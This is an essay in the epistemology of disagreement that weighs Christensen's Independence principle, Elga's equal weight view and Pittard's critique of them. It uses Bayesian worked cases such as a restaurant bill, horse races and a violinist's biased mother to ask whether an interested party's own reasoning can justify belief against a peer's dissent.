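# Whether an interested party's own assessment can justify belief against outside disagreement

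## Interested parties, evidence and disagreement between equals

The epistemology of disagreement studies what people should believe once they learn that somebody else has looked at the same question and reached a different answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers did not study the subject rigorously as a group until the twenty-first century. Many of its stock examples involve two people who have little at stake in the answer. Deciding what to believe is harder when one of them is an interested party, someone who gains or loses depending on which answer people accept.

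Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a woman who thinks it highly likely that her son is the best violinist in his school. A friend who has also heard the boy play many times thinks it a good deal less likely. Both have ample evidence, most of it shared. Christensen thinks it obvious that the friend need not revise the lower estimate. Parents tend to overrate their children, and the friend can know this without first settling how good this boy is.

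Christensen tells the story from the friend's side, while the question here concerns the mother. She wants her son to have the chair and has judged the matter in his favour, but a competent outsider disagrees. Can her own evidence and reasoning still justify her original belief?

### Keeping a belief, discounting a critic, relying on a verdict

That question is easy to confuse with two others, though the answers can differ. One is whether the mother may discount her friend's opinion, that is, treat it as little or no reason to think again. The other is whether anyone else, such as the teacher who seats the orchestra, may rely on the mother's verdict.

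Suppose the mother starts with a credence (a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.95 that her son is the best. She might take her friend's disagreement seriously, lower her credence to 0.8, and still believe that he is the best.

A person can also respond reasonably to new evidence and still hold an unreasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bub, who believes, out of bias and a poor reading of the evidence, that Japan is a totalitarian state. When he learns of a film of Japanese police beating protesters, his confidence doesn't change. This response is reasonable because the news gives him no cause for doubt, but his belief remains unreasonable. Likewise, the mother does nothing wrong by ignoring a critic who plainly knows nothing about music, but her confidence may still be unjustified, since his incompetence is no evidence for her belief.

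Whether other people can rely on an interested party's assessment is a separate question. In another of Christensen's cases, he vividly remembers having bacon and eggs for breakfast, while his friend thinks it moderately likely that he had cereal. He may keep his belief and discount hers, because he has evidence that she lacks. The original case doesn't involve a bet, but if he stood to win one by having eaten bacon and eggs, his memory would be just as good. Whoever had to settle the bet, however, wouldn't have that memory and would have to rely on his testimony, which he would profit from giving.

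The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose list appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice in that position can use to decide whom to trust when experts conflict: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of further experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A stake is therefore only one consideration against a witness, and a good enough track record could outweigh it. The two women can suspend judgement about who plays best, but the music teacher has to decide whom to seat, and even leaving the chair empty would be a decision.

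### Two senses of "partisan"

The word "partisan" can also cause confusion, because it can describe a person with a stake or a person who argues from reasons that the other side disputes. The violinist's mother is partisan in both senses. She wants her son to get the chair, and she trusts her own assessment of his playing, which her friend disputes.

An interested party can have reasons that the other side accepts. Suppose the school holds an audition behind a screen, the mother and her friend agree beforehand that it is a fair test, and the boy comes first. The mother wants this result as much as ever, but her friend now accepts her reason for believing that he is the best. Philosophers call a reason like this dispute-independent, because people can see its force without taking a side. Benton (2020), in *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*, a review of the philosopher John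 Pittard's book of that title, suggests picturing it as a reason that a person could endorse before knowing which side of the dispute she would end up on, and the audition result fits that description.

A person can also rely on disputed reasons when she has no stake in the answer, as in a case of Pittard's that Benton retells. Sierra and Arjun, two mathematics students with equally good records, disagree about the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors, revealing no car, and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. Arjun argues that switching brings no advantage. Sierra argues, correctly, that it wins two times in three. Neither can find a flaw in the other's argument, and neither stands to gain from being right. If Sierra keeps her answer because her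 own argument convinces her, she is relying on the argument that Arjun disputes.

Having a stake in a question and relying on a disputed reason call for different treatment. A stake affects how likely a person is to have judged badly. When a reason is disputed, the issue is whether she may keep relying on it while the dispute lasts, which arises even if she has no stake in the outcome. The technical term "partisan justification" concerns disputed reasons, not stakes. Matheson (2020), in *Debating the Significance of Disagreement*, explains it as justification for a credence that does not rest on neutral, third-person reasons for thinking oneself reliable on the matter.

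### The detective who stayed up all night

When the friend points out that parents overrate their children, she offers evidence about the mother but none about the boy's playing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* isolates this kind of evidence in a case taken from a 2013 paper by Rotondo.

A detective stays up all night studying the evidence on a crime and concludes that Lefty, not Righty, very likely did it. When she phones her lieutenant with this conclusion, she learns from him that every time she has worked through the night before, her reasoning has been atrocious, although nothing seemed wrong to her at the time. Many epistemologists think she should now be much less confident that Lefty did it.

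Yet her track record after sleepless nights has no direct bearing on whether Lefty did it. It would be the same if Righty had done it, and an officer who read the same file after a full night's sleep could ignore it. The contents of the file are first-order evidence, which bears on the question itself. Her track record is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether she has judged the first-order evidence well. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, and her track record is one if it does this to her suspicion of Lefty.

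Other defeaters are more ordinary. Someone sees a wall that looks red and then discovers a red light shining on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains, he can still think that he responded sensibly to what he saw, because he has learned only that looking red is a poor guide in this light. The detective, by contrast, has to wonder whether the file ever pointed to Lefty. Her doubt would also have applied equally to the opposite conclusion, whereas the red light gives no reason to doubt a belief that the wall is not red.

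The same entry lists bias along with fatigue as a source of higher-order evidence, which puts the violinist's mother in roughly the detective's position. Neither can settle the matter by checking how her reasoning feels, since impaired reasoning may feel normal. The mother's evidence against herself is weaker, though, because it is a generalisation about parents, and some parents of good violinists are right, whereas the lieutenant reports the detective's own unbroken record of failure.

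The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lasonen-Aarnio and Titelbaum as dissenters from the verdict on the detective. They hold that she should not lower her confidence if she assessed the file correctly. They have a point, because the file supports Lefty's guilt exactly as strongly after the telephone call as before it. But if she accepts the lieutenant's news and keeps her conclusion, she is in the odd position of being sure of Lefty's guilt while thinking that she has probably misjudged the evidence for it. Horowitz raises a further objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in discussing a pilot short of oxygen. If a thinker may keep her conclusion in this way once, she may do so many times, count each conclusion as a success, and infer from her record that she was never impaired. That looks absurd, which is a good reason to side with the majority.

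### Two friends and a restaurant bill

When two equally well-informed people read the same evidence differently, their disagreement, like the lieutenant's news, is some sign that one of them has misread it. How much this should worry either of them depends on how they compare.

An epistemic peer is someone as well placed as oneself, in evidence and ability, to judge the disputed question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the relevant factors: ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, attention, distractions, intellectual virtues and relevant biases. Some philosophers require peers to match on every factor, but a looser definition, which is easier to apply, requires only that the differences cancel out. Because bias is one of the factors, a person with high standing in a field is not necessarily well placed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example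 of a leading researcher on a contested scientific question, who might be less well placed than a well-informed non-specialist if her personal involvement has biased her judgement.

The best-known case of disagreement between peers is Christensen's. Five friends at a restaurant see the total on the bill and agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly, regardless of who ordered what. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have done this many times before and usually agree; when they don't, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired or alert, has had noticeably more wine or coffee than the other, or felt more or less sure than usual of this sum. Both will pay whatever the share turns out to be, so they have the same stake in the answer.

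Christensen concludes that he should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45, until he gives the two answers roughly equal credence. She should likewise become less confident of $45 and more confident of $43. That both should lose confidence "strikes many people as obvious", as Bogardus and Burton (2023) write in *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight*. This does not mean that they should settle on $44, which neither has any reason to believe. Equal credence also need not mean one half each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who have found that when their answers differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the remaining 20%. On that record, each should give his or her own answer a credence of about 0.4 the next time they disagree.

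If he dismisses her answer by reasoning that the share is $43 and she must therefore have made a mistake, she can dismiss his answer in the same way. And if such reasoning were acceptable, anyone could use it to dismiss any evidence against any belief.

Christensen has a more searching reply, which he develops with two weather forecasters but which applies equally to the friends working out the bill. Before they start, each friend would say that if their answers differ, either of them is equally likely to be wrong. Each also knows that he or she would then have an apparently convincing calculation in mind. So when their answers do differ, neither learns anything new from having such a calculation. Christensen compares this to two watches of the same make and age, both with good records, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Nobody thinks a watch deserves more trust because it is on their own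 wrist.

On questions less clear-cut than arithmetic, one response to disagreement is to hold that two people can respond differently to the same evidence and both be fully rational. Christensen tests this view on two doctors who share a patient. One gives 65% to theory A and 35% to theory B, because A is simpler; the other reverses the figures, because B fits the data a little better. The treatment that goes with theory A is excruciating. It seems wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it if she grants that the evidence supports her colleague's figures equally well. The same evidence may sometimes permit both mild belief and suspended judgement. But the disputes that trouble people are mostly between confident belief and confident disbelief, and it is a much bolder claim that the same evidence permits both of those.

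Philosophers disagree about how widely the lesson of the bill example applies. Strong conciliationists think that disagreement with peers always calls for giving their opinion equal weight. Defenders of the steadfast view think that a person can rationally keep a belief that a peer rejects. Resistance to conciliation stems partly from a worry that Peter van Inwagen raised about philosophy, politics and religion, where equally qualified people disagree about nearly everything. If peers must always give each other's opinions equal weight, hardly anyone is entitled to a view on these subjects. Weak conciliationism, which Pittard defends, lies between the two positions. It accepts that disagreement often calls for less confidence, but not that it always calls for strict impartiality between the two sides.

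Pittard agrees with Christensen that the two diners should become less confident in their answers, but they disagree about why, so the bill example doesn't show which philosopher is right. Christensen's explanation is that the man who reached $43 must judge which diner made the mistake without relying on the disputed calculation. If that rule always holds, the violinist's mother may not rely on what she heard in her son's playing when she decides whether to trust herself or her friend.

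## Must the reasons for trusting oneself be independent of the dispute?

Christensen calls this rule Independence. His 2007 version, which Bogardus and Burton quote, applies it to the possible explanations of a disagreement, such as that he made a mistake or that she did. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) applies it to the critic's credentials. A person deciding how far a critic's opinion should change her belief should judge how well placed the critic is without relying on the reasoning that led her to that belief.

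The violinist's mother may still discount her friend's opinion for many reasons, for example that the friend is hard of hearing or heard the boy only when he had a cold. But she may not argue that her friend must have a poor ear because anyone with a good one would have noticed how well he plays.

Christensen considered a narrower rule, which would set aside the disputed belief but not the reasoning behind it. Under that rule, the man who reached $43 could say that the share before rounding is $42.87, so $45 can't be right. He would be relying on the step before his answer instead of the answer itself, and he could dismiss his friend just as easily. A wide rule is also a problem, because almost everything a person believes may lend some distant support to the disputed belief, and someone who set all of it aside would have nothing left with which to judge a critic. Christensen's tentative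 solution is to set aside only the steps that the two people dispute. If the friend accepts $42.87 and still insists on $45, the man may treat the $42.87 as a reason to doubt her.

### Elga's rule

The philosopher Adam Elga arrived at a similar rule by way of probabilities. According to Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, a person who learns that an adviser disagrees with her should ask what she would have expected before she thought the question through. Supposing that the two of them were going to disagree, in circumstances like these, how likely did she think it that she would be the one who was right? That should now be her probability that she is right:

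new probability (I am right) = prior probability (I am right, given that we disagree in circumstances C)

The circumstances can include how much coffee each person has drunk, how much scratch paper each had, and how sure each felt. Suppose someone knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and before any dispute is 80% confident that he would be the mistaken one if they disagreed on a hot day. If they then disagree on a hot day, she should be 80% confident that he is mistaken. But the circumstances can't include the details of her reasoning. If they did, she could work out the probability only by thinking through the disputed question, and Elga's rule would reduce to the ordinary advice to consider everything one learns.

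For Elga, a person's "prior" assessment of her critic is what she would think of him if she set aside the disputed reasoning and relied on the rest of what she now believes. It need not be an opinion she held earlier, since she may have made up her mind about the question years before she met him. Similarly, someone who has met Jennifer Lopez and read about her in the tabloids can ask what he would think of Lopez without the tabloids.

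Elga calls his position the equal weight view because the rule tells equals to give each other equal weight, but it does not require anyone to take absurd answers seriously. If one diner calculates each share of a modest bill as $28 and her friend gets $280, she can stay confident in her answer. Before doing the sum, she would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other answer struck her as insane. Elga adds that she loses this advantage if her friend finds $28 equally insane and each of them has been right in half of their past disputes of this kind.

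### The case for a rule of this kind

Without a rule like this, a diner could dismiss his friend just for getting a different answer. Christensen points out that a non-expert could then dismiss a whole field of experts in the same way.

Elga argues that even a mild preference for one's own opinion leads to an absurd conclusion. Two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of races without learning the official results. Suppose that one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about seventy, so she should be almost certain that she has the better record and is the better judge. Elga calls this absurd even if she really has judged the races better, because she has only compared her verdicts with her friend's, and that gives her no evidence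 that hers were better.

A rule that forbids people to use their own reasoning may also seem to discard evidence. Thomas Kelly pressed this objection with a case that Christensen retells. Two peers, nicknamed Right and Wrong, consider the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. Right adopts 0.2 and Wrong adopts 0.8. When they learn of their disagreement, both move to 0.5, and it no longer seems to matter that Right had reasoned well.

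Christensen replies that rationality requires more than taking proper account of a peer's dissent. Wrong has done that much by moving to 0.5, but his new credence is not fully rational, because the original evidence still counts against it. Right's new credence is rational, because she responded well to the original evidence and then to Wrong's opinion, which was misleading evidence. This answers the charge that the two end up equally rational, but it still leaves Right at 0.5. People who think she is entitled to a credence closer to 0.2 therefore have a motive for rejecting Independence.

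### The master argument and its three constraints

Pittard rejects it, and his reasons emerge from his reply to an argument for religious scepticism. He calls it the master argument, and Benton and Matheson both set it out in their reviews. Applied to a religious believer, it runs as follows:

1. Her religious outlook is justified only if she has justification for believing that a reliable process produced most of her religious beliefs.
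2. Because she knows how widely people disagree about religion, she should believe that the processes by which otherwise qualified people form religious beliefs are, taken as a whole, very unreliable.
3. She lacks justification for believing that her own process is significantly more reliable than theirs are collectively.
4. If premises 2 and 3 are true, she lacks justification for believing that a reliable process produced most of her religious beliefs.
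5. She therefore lacks that justification.
6. Her religious outlook is therefore not justified.

Premise 2 is fairly easy to accept. If qualified people divide evenly among five mutually incompatible religious outlooks, at least four fifths of them are wrong. The believer can still escape the conclusion if she has grounds for thinking her own way of forming beliefs is better than the typical one, but according to premise 3 she has none. Pittard thinks this is the weakest premise. He argues that its defenders rely on three constraints on the reasons that could justify her in thinking she is better placed.

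The internal reason constraint requires a religious believer's reason for trusting herself over her critics to be one she can discern from her own perspective. Suppose God has given her a reliable religious sense and given her critics none, but nothing she is aware of indicates this. Her reliable sense then gives her no reason to trust herself over them.

The agent impartiality constraint requires that a person's reason for trusting herself also be a good one from a third-person point of view. She may not give her own experiences or arguments extra weight just because they are hers.

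The reasons impartiality constraint also requires that the reason be dispute-independent. This is Independence applied to the believer's opinion of her own reliability. To meet all three constraints, a theist must show that theists judge religious questions better than other people do, without relying on anything that makes theism seem true to her. She probably can't do this, so premise 3 follows.

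Pittard accepts the internal reason and agent impartiality constraints but rejects reasons impartiality. Agent impartiality forbids Sierra, the student who was right about the Monty Hall problem, to favour her answer because it is hers. It allows her to favour it because her argument is sound, since a bystander who followed the argument would have the same reason to side with her. Only reasons impartiality rules that out, because Arjun disputes the soundness of the argument. Benton doubts that the distinction is so clear. To him, Sierra's reliance on what she sees in her own argument feels very much like the partiality towards herself that Pittard says he rejects. Pittard could reply that the bystander would have the same reason, but that helps only if another person could share Sierra's insight.

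He also argues against the people most likely to use the master argument. An atheist who wants it to refute theism needs reasons impartiality to establish premise 3. But she has no dispute-independent proof that atheists are the better judges of religion either, so the constraint would count against her own outlook too. This should worry an atheist, though an agnostic could accept it.

Matheson objects that the master argument emphasizes unreliable processes, when the real threat is that reliable ones sometimes fail. Both diners do mental arithmetic reliably, but their disagreement still troubles them. Someone who proved that her way of forming beliefs was excellent would still have to ask whether she had made a mistake this time. Matheson is right, but the correction does not affect the argument over reasons impartiality, because one can equally well demand dispute-independent reasons for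 thinking that the other person made the mistake.

### The restaurant bill without Independence

The restaurant bill case gives Independence its strongest support, so Pittard needs another explanation of why both diners should lose confidence. He uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. If the man's answer is wrong, his friend will very probably announce a different one, whereas if it is right, she will do so only if she has made a mistake. Disagreement is therefore much more likely if he is wrong, so he should become less confident when it occurs.

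Suppose that the friends' mistakes are independent and that two wrong answers always differ. The middle column gives the chances when each friend gets such sums right 90% of the time, and the right-hand column gives them when a man is right 99% of the time and his friend 90%.

| | Both right 90% of the time | He is right 99%, she 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only he is right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 |
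| Only she is right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Both are wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| They disagree (sum of the above) | 0.19 | 0.109 |
| He is right, given that they disagree | 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47 | 0.099 / 0.109 ≈ 0.91 |

She is certain to disagree if he is wrong and has a one in ten chance of disagreeing if he is right, so in both columns her disagreement has a likelihood ratio of ten to one against him. If he starts with odds of 9 to 1 in his favour, it lowers them to 9 to 10. If he starts at 99 to 1, it lowers them to 99 to 10, which still favours him.

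Elga's rule gives the same figures, and Christensen does not dispute them. They disagree about what the starting figure may be based on. In the table, it is based on a track record, which both diners can accept.

Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey have argued against Independence using a variant of the case. In Christensen's telling, the man works out the share on paper, checks it, and repeats the whole thing several times on a well-tested calculator, getting $43 every time. His friend seems to have been just as careful, yet she announces $45. Most people think he should hardly lower his confidence in his answer. Sosa concludes that the man may discount her answer because of the disagreement alone, without any independent reason. Lackey likewise thinks such cases show that Independence is mistaken.

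Christensen thinks the man does have an independent reason. His explanation draws heavily on Lackey's own analysis, though he reaches the opposite conclusion about Independence. After so much checking, ordinary slips are so unlikely that somebody is probably joking, lying or drugged. The man knows that he isn't joking, but he can't be as sure about her.

Suppose, for illustration, that his friend announces a false answer as a joke one time in a thousand. If each person's mental arithmetic is right 90% of the time, allowing for jokes raises his probability of being right only from 0.474 to 0.476. If careful checking reduces each person's errors to one in a million, allowing for jokes puts that probability at about 0.999. He could have reasoned this way before he saw the bill, so the reasoning does not rely on his calculation, and the case is not a counterexample to Independence.

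Christensen also argues for a limit on what Pittard's explanation can achieve. If two people split a $71.20 bill, adding a 20% tip and rounding up, each share must be $43, regardless of who is tired or who disagrees. If the man relied fully on his calculation, he would be certain, and his friend's answer would not change his confidence. He can start from 90% only by partly setting the calculation aside and treating himself as someone who usually gets sums right. Pittard's explanation does not need Independence as a separate principle, but it uses a starting figure that the man reaches by doing roughly what Independence requires.

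Bogardus and Burton report Pittard's reply that, by the time the diners compare answers, the steps of a sum done in the head have faded, and the man can no longer see that they were sound. The internal reason constraint is then enough to rule out his relying on them. This seems right about mental arithmetic, but it would not apply to someone who still has the whole argument in view. The restaurant case therefore can't decide between Christensen, who would have her set the argument aside once a peer rejects it, and Pittard, who would let her go on using it.

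### Opponents who are too sure

Bayes' theorem also shows why two people who disagree should not conciliate by simply averaging their credences, a method Christensen rejects. If he reaches a credence of 0.92 and a peer, working separately, reaches 0.91, her opinion confirms his, and he should raise his credence above 0.92 instead of lowering it to 0.915.

Averaging also gives too much influence to people who overstate their confidence. If someone with a credence of 0.2 averages with a peer at 0.8, she ends at 0.5. If the peer says he is certain, she ends at 0.6. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that existing conciliatory rules go wrong when opponents are sure, or almost sure, of their opinions, and that a Bayesian form of conciliationism handles such cases.

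She can treat his declaration as evidence and ask how much more often people like him make it when the claim is true than when it is false. If they make it only one and a half times as often, she should raise her probability for the claim from 0.2 to about 0.27. Mulligan adds that his approach can handle several opponents at once, different degrees of competence, and opinions that people have not formed independently. Independence matters when there are many critics, because ten people who took their view from the same newspaper column do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

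Elga's framework has a further technical problem. Adjusting for a critic and then learning something else can give a different result from doing the same things in reverse, and *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) traces two unwelcome consequences of the framework to this dependence on order. Averaging shows how this can happen, though Elga doesn't recommend it as a general method. Suppose two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a claim, and both learn a fact that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. They end at 0.9 if they average before learning the fact, but at about 0.74 if they average afterwards.

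Mulligan uses Bayes' theorem to defend conciliation, while Pittard uses it to limit conciliation. Both can do so because the theorem describes how to revise a credence but doesn't settle whether a person's starting credence may rest on reasons that her critic rejects.

### Critics disqualified by one's own theory

Track records make the restaurant case easy to resolve. But many disputes have no track records that both sides accept, and one side's beliefs may include a theory about who is fit to judge.

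The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who converts to a religion which teaches that the wealthy are often biased about spiritual matters. When his wealthy friend rejects the religion, he is not much troubled, because he already had this reason to distrust her opinion. He has violated Independence, since that reason depends on the religion she disputes. His reasoning still differs from that of a diner who says his friend must be wrong because she got $45. Anyone in any dispute could reason as the diner does, whereas the convert's reason applies only to the wealthy, and he had it before he knew what she thought. The encyclopedia suggests that the convert's reasoning is less obviously objectionable, and that a weaker principle than Independence might be enough to rule out the diner's.

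The convert's reasoning looks worse when a less sympathetic person uses it. Suppose a man thinks that women are bad at business, and his accountant, a woman, tells him that his firm is insolvent. Like the convert, he had his reason for discounting the critic before she spoke, and that reason applies only to some critics. If the convert's form of reasoning is acceptable, so is this man's.

However, a rule against using any theory of who judges well would be too strict. A barman who takes away a drunk customer's car keys relies on such a theory, and the customer may well dispute it. The woman who discounts a mother's opinion of her own son also relies on one. What people have learned about other drunks and other parents supports these theories independently of the dispute. The convert's only ground for his theory is the religion itself, and the employer's theory seems to rest only on his prejudice.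 Requiring independent support captures this difference rather well. The requirement is especially important for interested parties, who can easily come up with a theory on which only their supporters are qualified to judge.

Elga's version of the rule is more permissive here than it first appears. Elga describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also disagreed about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how large a part rights play in ethics. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of these other questions and would probably be wrong about abortion too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, and the rule doesn't require her to give Beth's view equal weight.

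An obvious reply is that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as a single dispute and set aside her views on all of it. Elga answers that if she set aside that much, there would no longer be any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. This lets him avoid concluding that people must suspend judgement on everything controversial. He acknowledges that, on his view, people will defer mostly to those who already agree with them on neighbouring questions. Christensen doubts that Ann would have nothing to go on, because she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also observes that the pressure to concede seems to fade gradually as a disagreement widens, which is hard to explain if Ann's opinion of Beth's reliability disappears abruptly at some point.

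Strict Independence is hardest to accept in moral cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from Alvin Plantinga in which someone in colonial America feels strongly that slavery is abhorrent, while the majority accepts it. The encyclopedia uses the case against the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg, who holds that people need independent grounds for trusting any way of forming beliefs that is not both universal and unavoidable. The case also bears on Independence, which requires the colonist to explain why her moral judgement is better than her neighbours' without appealing to the wrongness of slavery or to the reasoning that convinced her of it. She might mention that slaveholders profit from the opinion they hold, or that nobody has asked enslaved people for theirs. But her conviction seems justified even if she has thought of neither point, and a rule that requires her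 to give it up looks wrong.

### Disagreeing with someone about everything

Extensive disagreement can count against the critic. Christensen supposes that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of their entries, while the other 1%, from a publisher that does no research, are right about only 1%. A reader has excellent reason to think hers is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a single yes-or-no question, her confidence in her almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to about 0.6. If the two books then disagree about sixteen more entries chosen at random, one of them is almost certainly worthless. Since she is more confident in her own, she can trust its answer to the first question again.

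People can respond in the same way to a stranger who contradicts them on two dozen unrelated points. They rely on the number of disagreements, not on who was right about any of them, so they respect Independence. They also need to think that the stranger is more likely than they are to be a hopeless judge.

Christensen then introduces a man in an aluminium-foil hat who denies even this. The man says that Elvis appeared to him in a waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. If a woman without a hat replies that her mind is in good order, she is relying on something he disputes. A philosophical sceptic who maintains that human faculties are systematically unreliable raises the same difficulty. Under a strict reading of Independence, the woman can use nothing that depends on trusting her faculties, so she has no permissible reason to think herself the better judge.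 If she must concede whenever she lacks such a reason, her disagreement with the man is enough to make her give up nearly all her beliefs.

### Conceding only to critics one has reason to trust

Christensen's solution is to keep Independence as a rule about how to assess a critic but weaken the rule about how to respond to that assessment. On a demanding version of the second rule, a person must move towards her critic's view unless she has good reason, independent of the dispute, to think she is better placed. On the version he prefers, she must move only if she has good independent reason to think the critic is about as well informed as she is and about as likely to have reasoned correctly. He later adds that she also needs reason to think the critic is sincere. The stronger these reasons are, the further she should move.

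Christensen argues that lacking an independent reason to favour either side is not a reason to rate them equally, because ignorance about two people differs from evidence that they are equals. The diners' years of shared results show that they are equally good at sums. But once she sets aside everything the man in the foil hat disputes, she has almost nothing left from which to judge how his reliability compares with hers.

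The weaker version therefore answers the sceptic without changing the verdict on the restaurant bill. It also explains why people have less reason to concede as a disagreement widens. Ann has some neutral reasons to respect Beth's opinion, but they are much weaker than a long record of correct answers. The colonist also has less reason to concede, though how much less depends on her reasons for trusting her neighbours. If she can say only that they are educated and sincere, she has little reason to trust them about slavery and may keep most of her confidence. If she also thinks they have judged well on many other moral questions, the same principle requires her to concede more.

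But this protection is available to anyone who disagrees with his critics widely enough. Suppose the employer who distrusts his accountant admits that she has correctly diagnosed the finances of a dozen other firms. He then has a strong independent reason to listen to her. If he instead believes that every woman's professional record is a fraud, he disputes that evidence too, and the weaker principle requires less of him. The convert can improve his position in the same way by adopting a religion that disputes more of what his friend believes. Even the man in the foil hat has little reason, given his own beliefs, to think that other people can reason.

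Christensen can reply, as he did to Kelly, that his principle concerns how to respond to a critic, and that a person who satisfies it may still hold a belief his evidence never supported. Given his other beliefs, the employer may not need to defer much to his accountant, but those beliefs may themselves be unreasonable. This is a fair answer, but it means that the weaker principle alone can't distinguish the colonist from the employer. The difference must depend largely on how good their own reasons are, and their critics reject those reasons.

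The weaker principle helps the violinist's mother very little. She and her friend have both heard her son play many times, and they presumably agree about most other violinists. She therefore has strong neutral reasons to take her friend's opinion seriously, and she should concede a good deal unless what she hears in her son's playing can itself justify keeping her own view.

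## Justification that does not rest on neutral reasons

The violinist's mother has partisan justification if what she hears in her son's playing is enough to justify her belief. Matheson explains partisan justification as the kind that does not rest on neutral reasons for trusting oneself.

She may have neutral reasons as well. Suppose she has spent years ranking other people's children at competitions, and the other judges mostly agreed with her. Her friend can see that this counts in her favour. The partisan part of her justification is whatever she would still have without that record.

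The definition only rules out neutral reasons as the basis for the justification, so it leaves open what justifies her belief instead. It also leaves open whether her friend, who heard the same playing and judged it differently, has just as much justification of the same kind.

### Treating oneself as an instrument

Pittard (2019), in *Fundamental disagreements and the limits of instrumentalism*, discusses instrumentalism, a view he thinks conciliationists have good reason to accept. As Benton quotes the definition, people should as far as possible treat what their faculties deliver like the readings of a complex instrument, and trust those readings only to the extent that they believe the instrument is reliable.

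Pittard adapts Elga's horse race example to show how this works. A man and his friend watch two horses finish almost level. In races this close, each of them picks the right winner 90% of the time, whichever horse wins, and the man had no reason beforehand to favour either horse. It looks to him as if Horse A won, so his credence that A won should be 0.9. When his friend then tells him that Horse B won, the man's credence should fall to 0.5.

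His confidence falls to 0.5 only if it started at exactly 0.9. If he had gone by how clear the finish looked to him and reached 0.95, his friend's opinion would have brought him down only to about 0.68. By Bayes' theorem, he can give her opinion equal weight only if he was already treating his own eyes as an instrument that is right nine times in ten. This is why Pittard thinks defenders of equal weight need instrumentalism. They could tell the man to go to 0.5 regardless of the theorem, but if he departs from it in a predictable way, a bookmaker could offer him a series of bets that each look fair when he takes them but together are certain to lose him money.

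A sensible user of an instrument also considers what she expected it to show. Pittard borrows an example from the philosopher Roger White. If a thermometer in Panama showed a hard frost, anyone would suspect the thermometer, however good its record.

The same is true of eyes. Suppose Horse A was the favourite, and the man expected it to win 80% of finishes this close. In a hundred such races, A would seem to him to win about 74 times, and he would be right about 72 of those times. B would seem to win about 26 times, and he would be right about 18 of those times. So when A seems to have won, his credence that he is right should be 72/74, or about 0.97. When B seems to have won, it should be only 18/26, or about 0.69, even though his eyes are equally reliable in both cases. Benton reports Pittard's complaint that many instrumentalists overlook this and base their trust on the instrument's reliability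 alone.

In the race with a favourite, the man should lower his probability that A won from 0.97 to 0.8 when his friend says that B won. If she also gave A an 80% chance before the race, she should raise hers from 0.31 to 0.8 when she hears what he saw. They now agree, though not at the midpoint between their earlier probabilities, because the opposite verdicts of two equally good judges cancel out, leaving the probability they both had before the race.

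### Starting probabilities

The man probably got his figure of 80% from evidence, such as how the two horses had run before. But to interpret that evidence, he needed some earlier view about how much past races show about future ones. If we set aside all of a person's evidence, what remains would be what philosophers call her ur-priors, or her judgements of how plausible various claims are before she has any evidence. Nobody has ever been without evidence, but ur-priors, like Elga's "prior" assessment of a critic, let us separate what a person's evidence contributes to her opinion from what she brings to it.

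For Pittard, a disagreement is fundamental if it arises from different starting points of this kind, and superficial if the two people share their starting points but one of them has misperceived or miscalculated something. The dispute about the violinist could be either. It is superficial if the mother missed a run of wrong notes that her friend heard. It may be fundamental if they heard the same notes and have always differed over how much expressive playing can make up for wrong ones.

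Instrumentalism leads to large concessions when a disagreement is superficial, as it did at the races, but much smaller ones when it is fundamental. Suppose the man and his friend have read the same form guide, and he gives Horse A an 80% chance of winning while she gives it 20%. It then looks to him as if A wins and to her as if B wins. If they both treat his eyes and hers as equally good instruments and follow Bayes' theorem, he stays at 80% and she stays at 20%.

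An instrumentalist might reply that the man should treat his 80% as one more reading and check that too. To do so, he would need a figure for how likely A was to win before taking that reading into account, and to check that figure he would need another. Benton explains that this is why nobody can take the instrumentalist attitude to all her opinions at once, or to her most basic opinion about the disputed claim. The definition includes the words "as far as possible" because of this limit.

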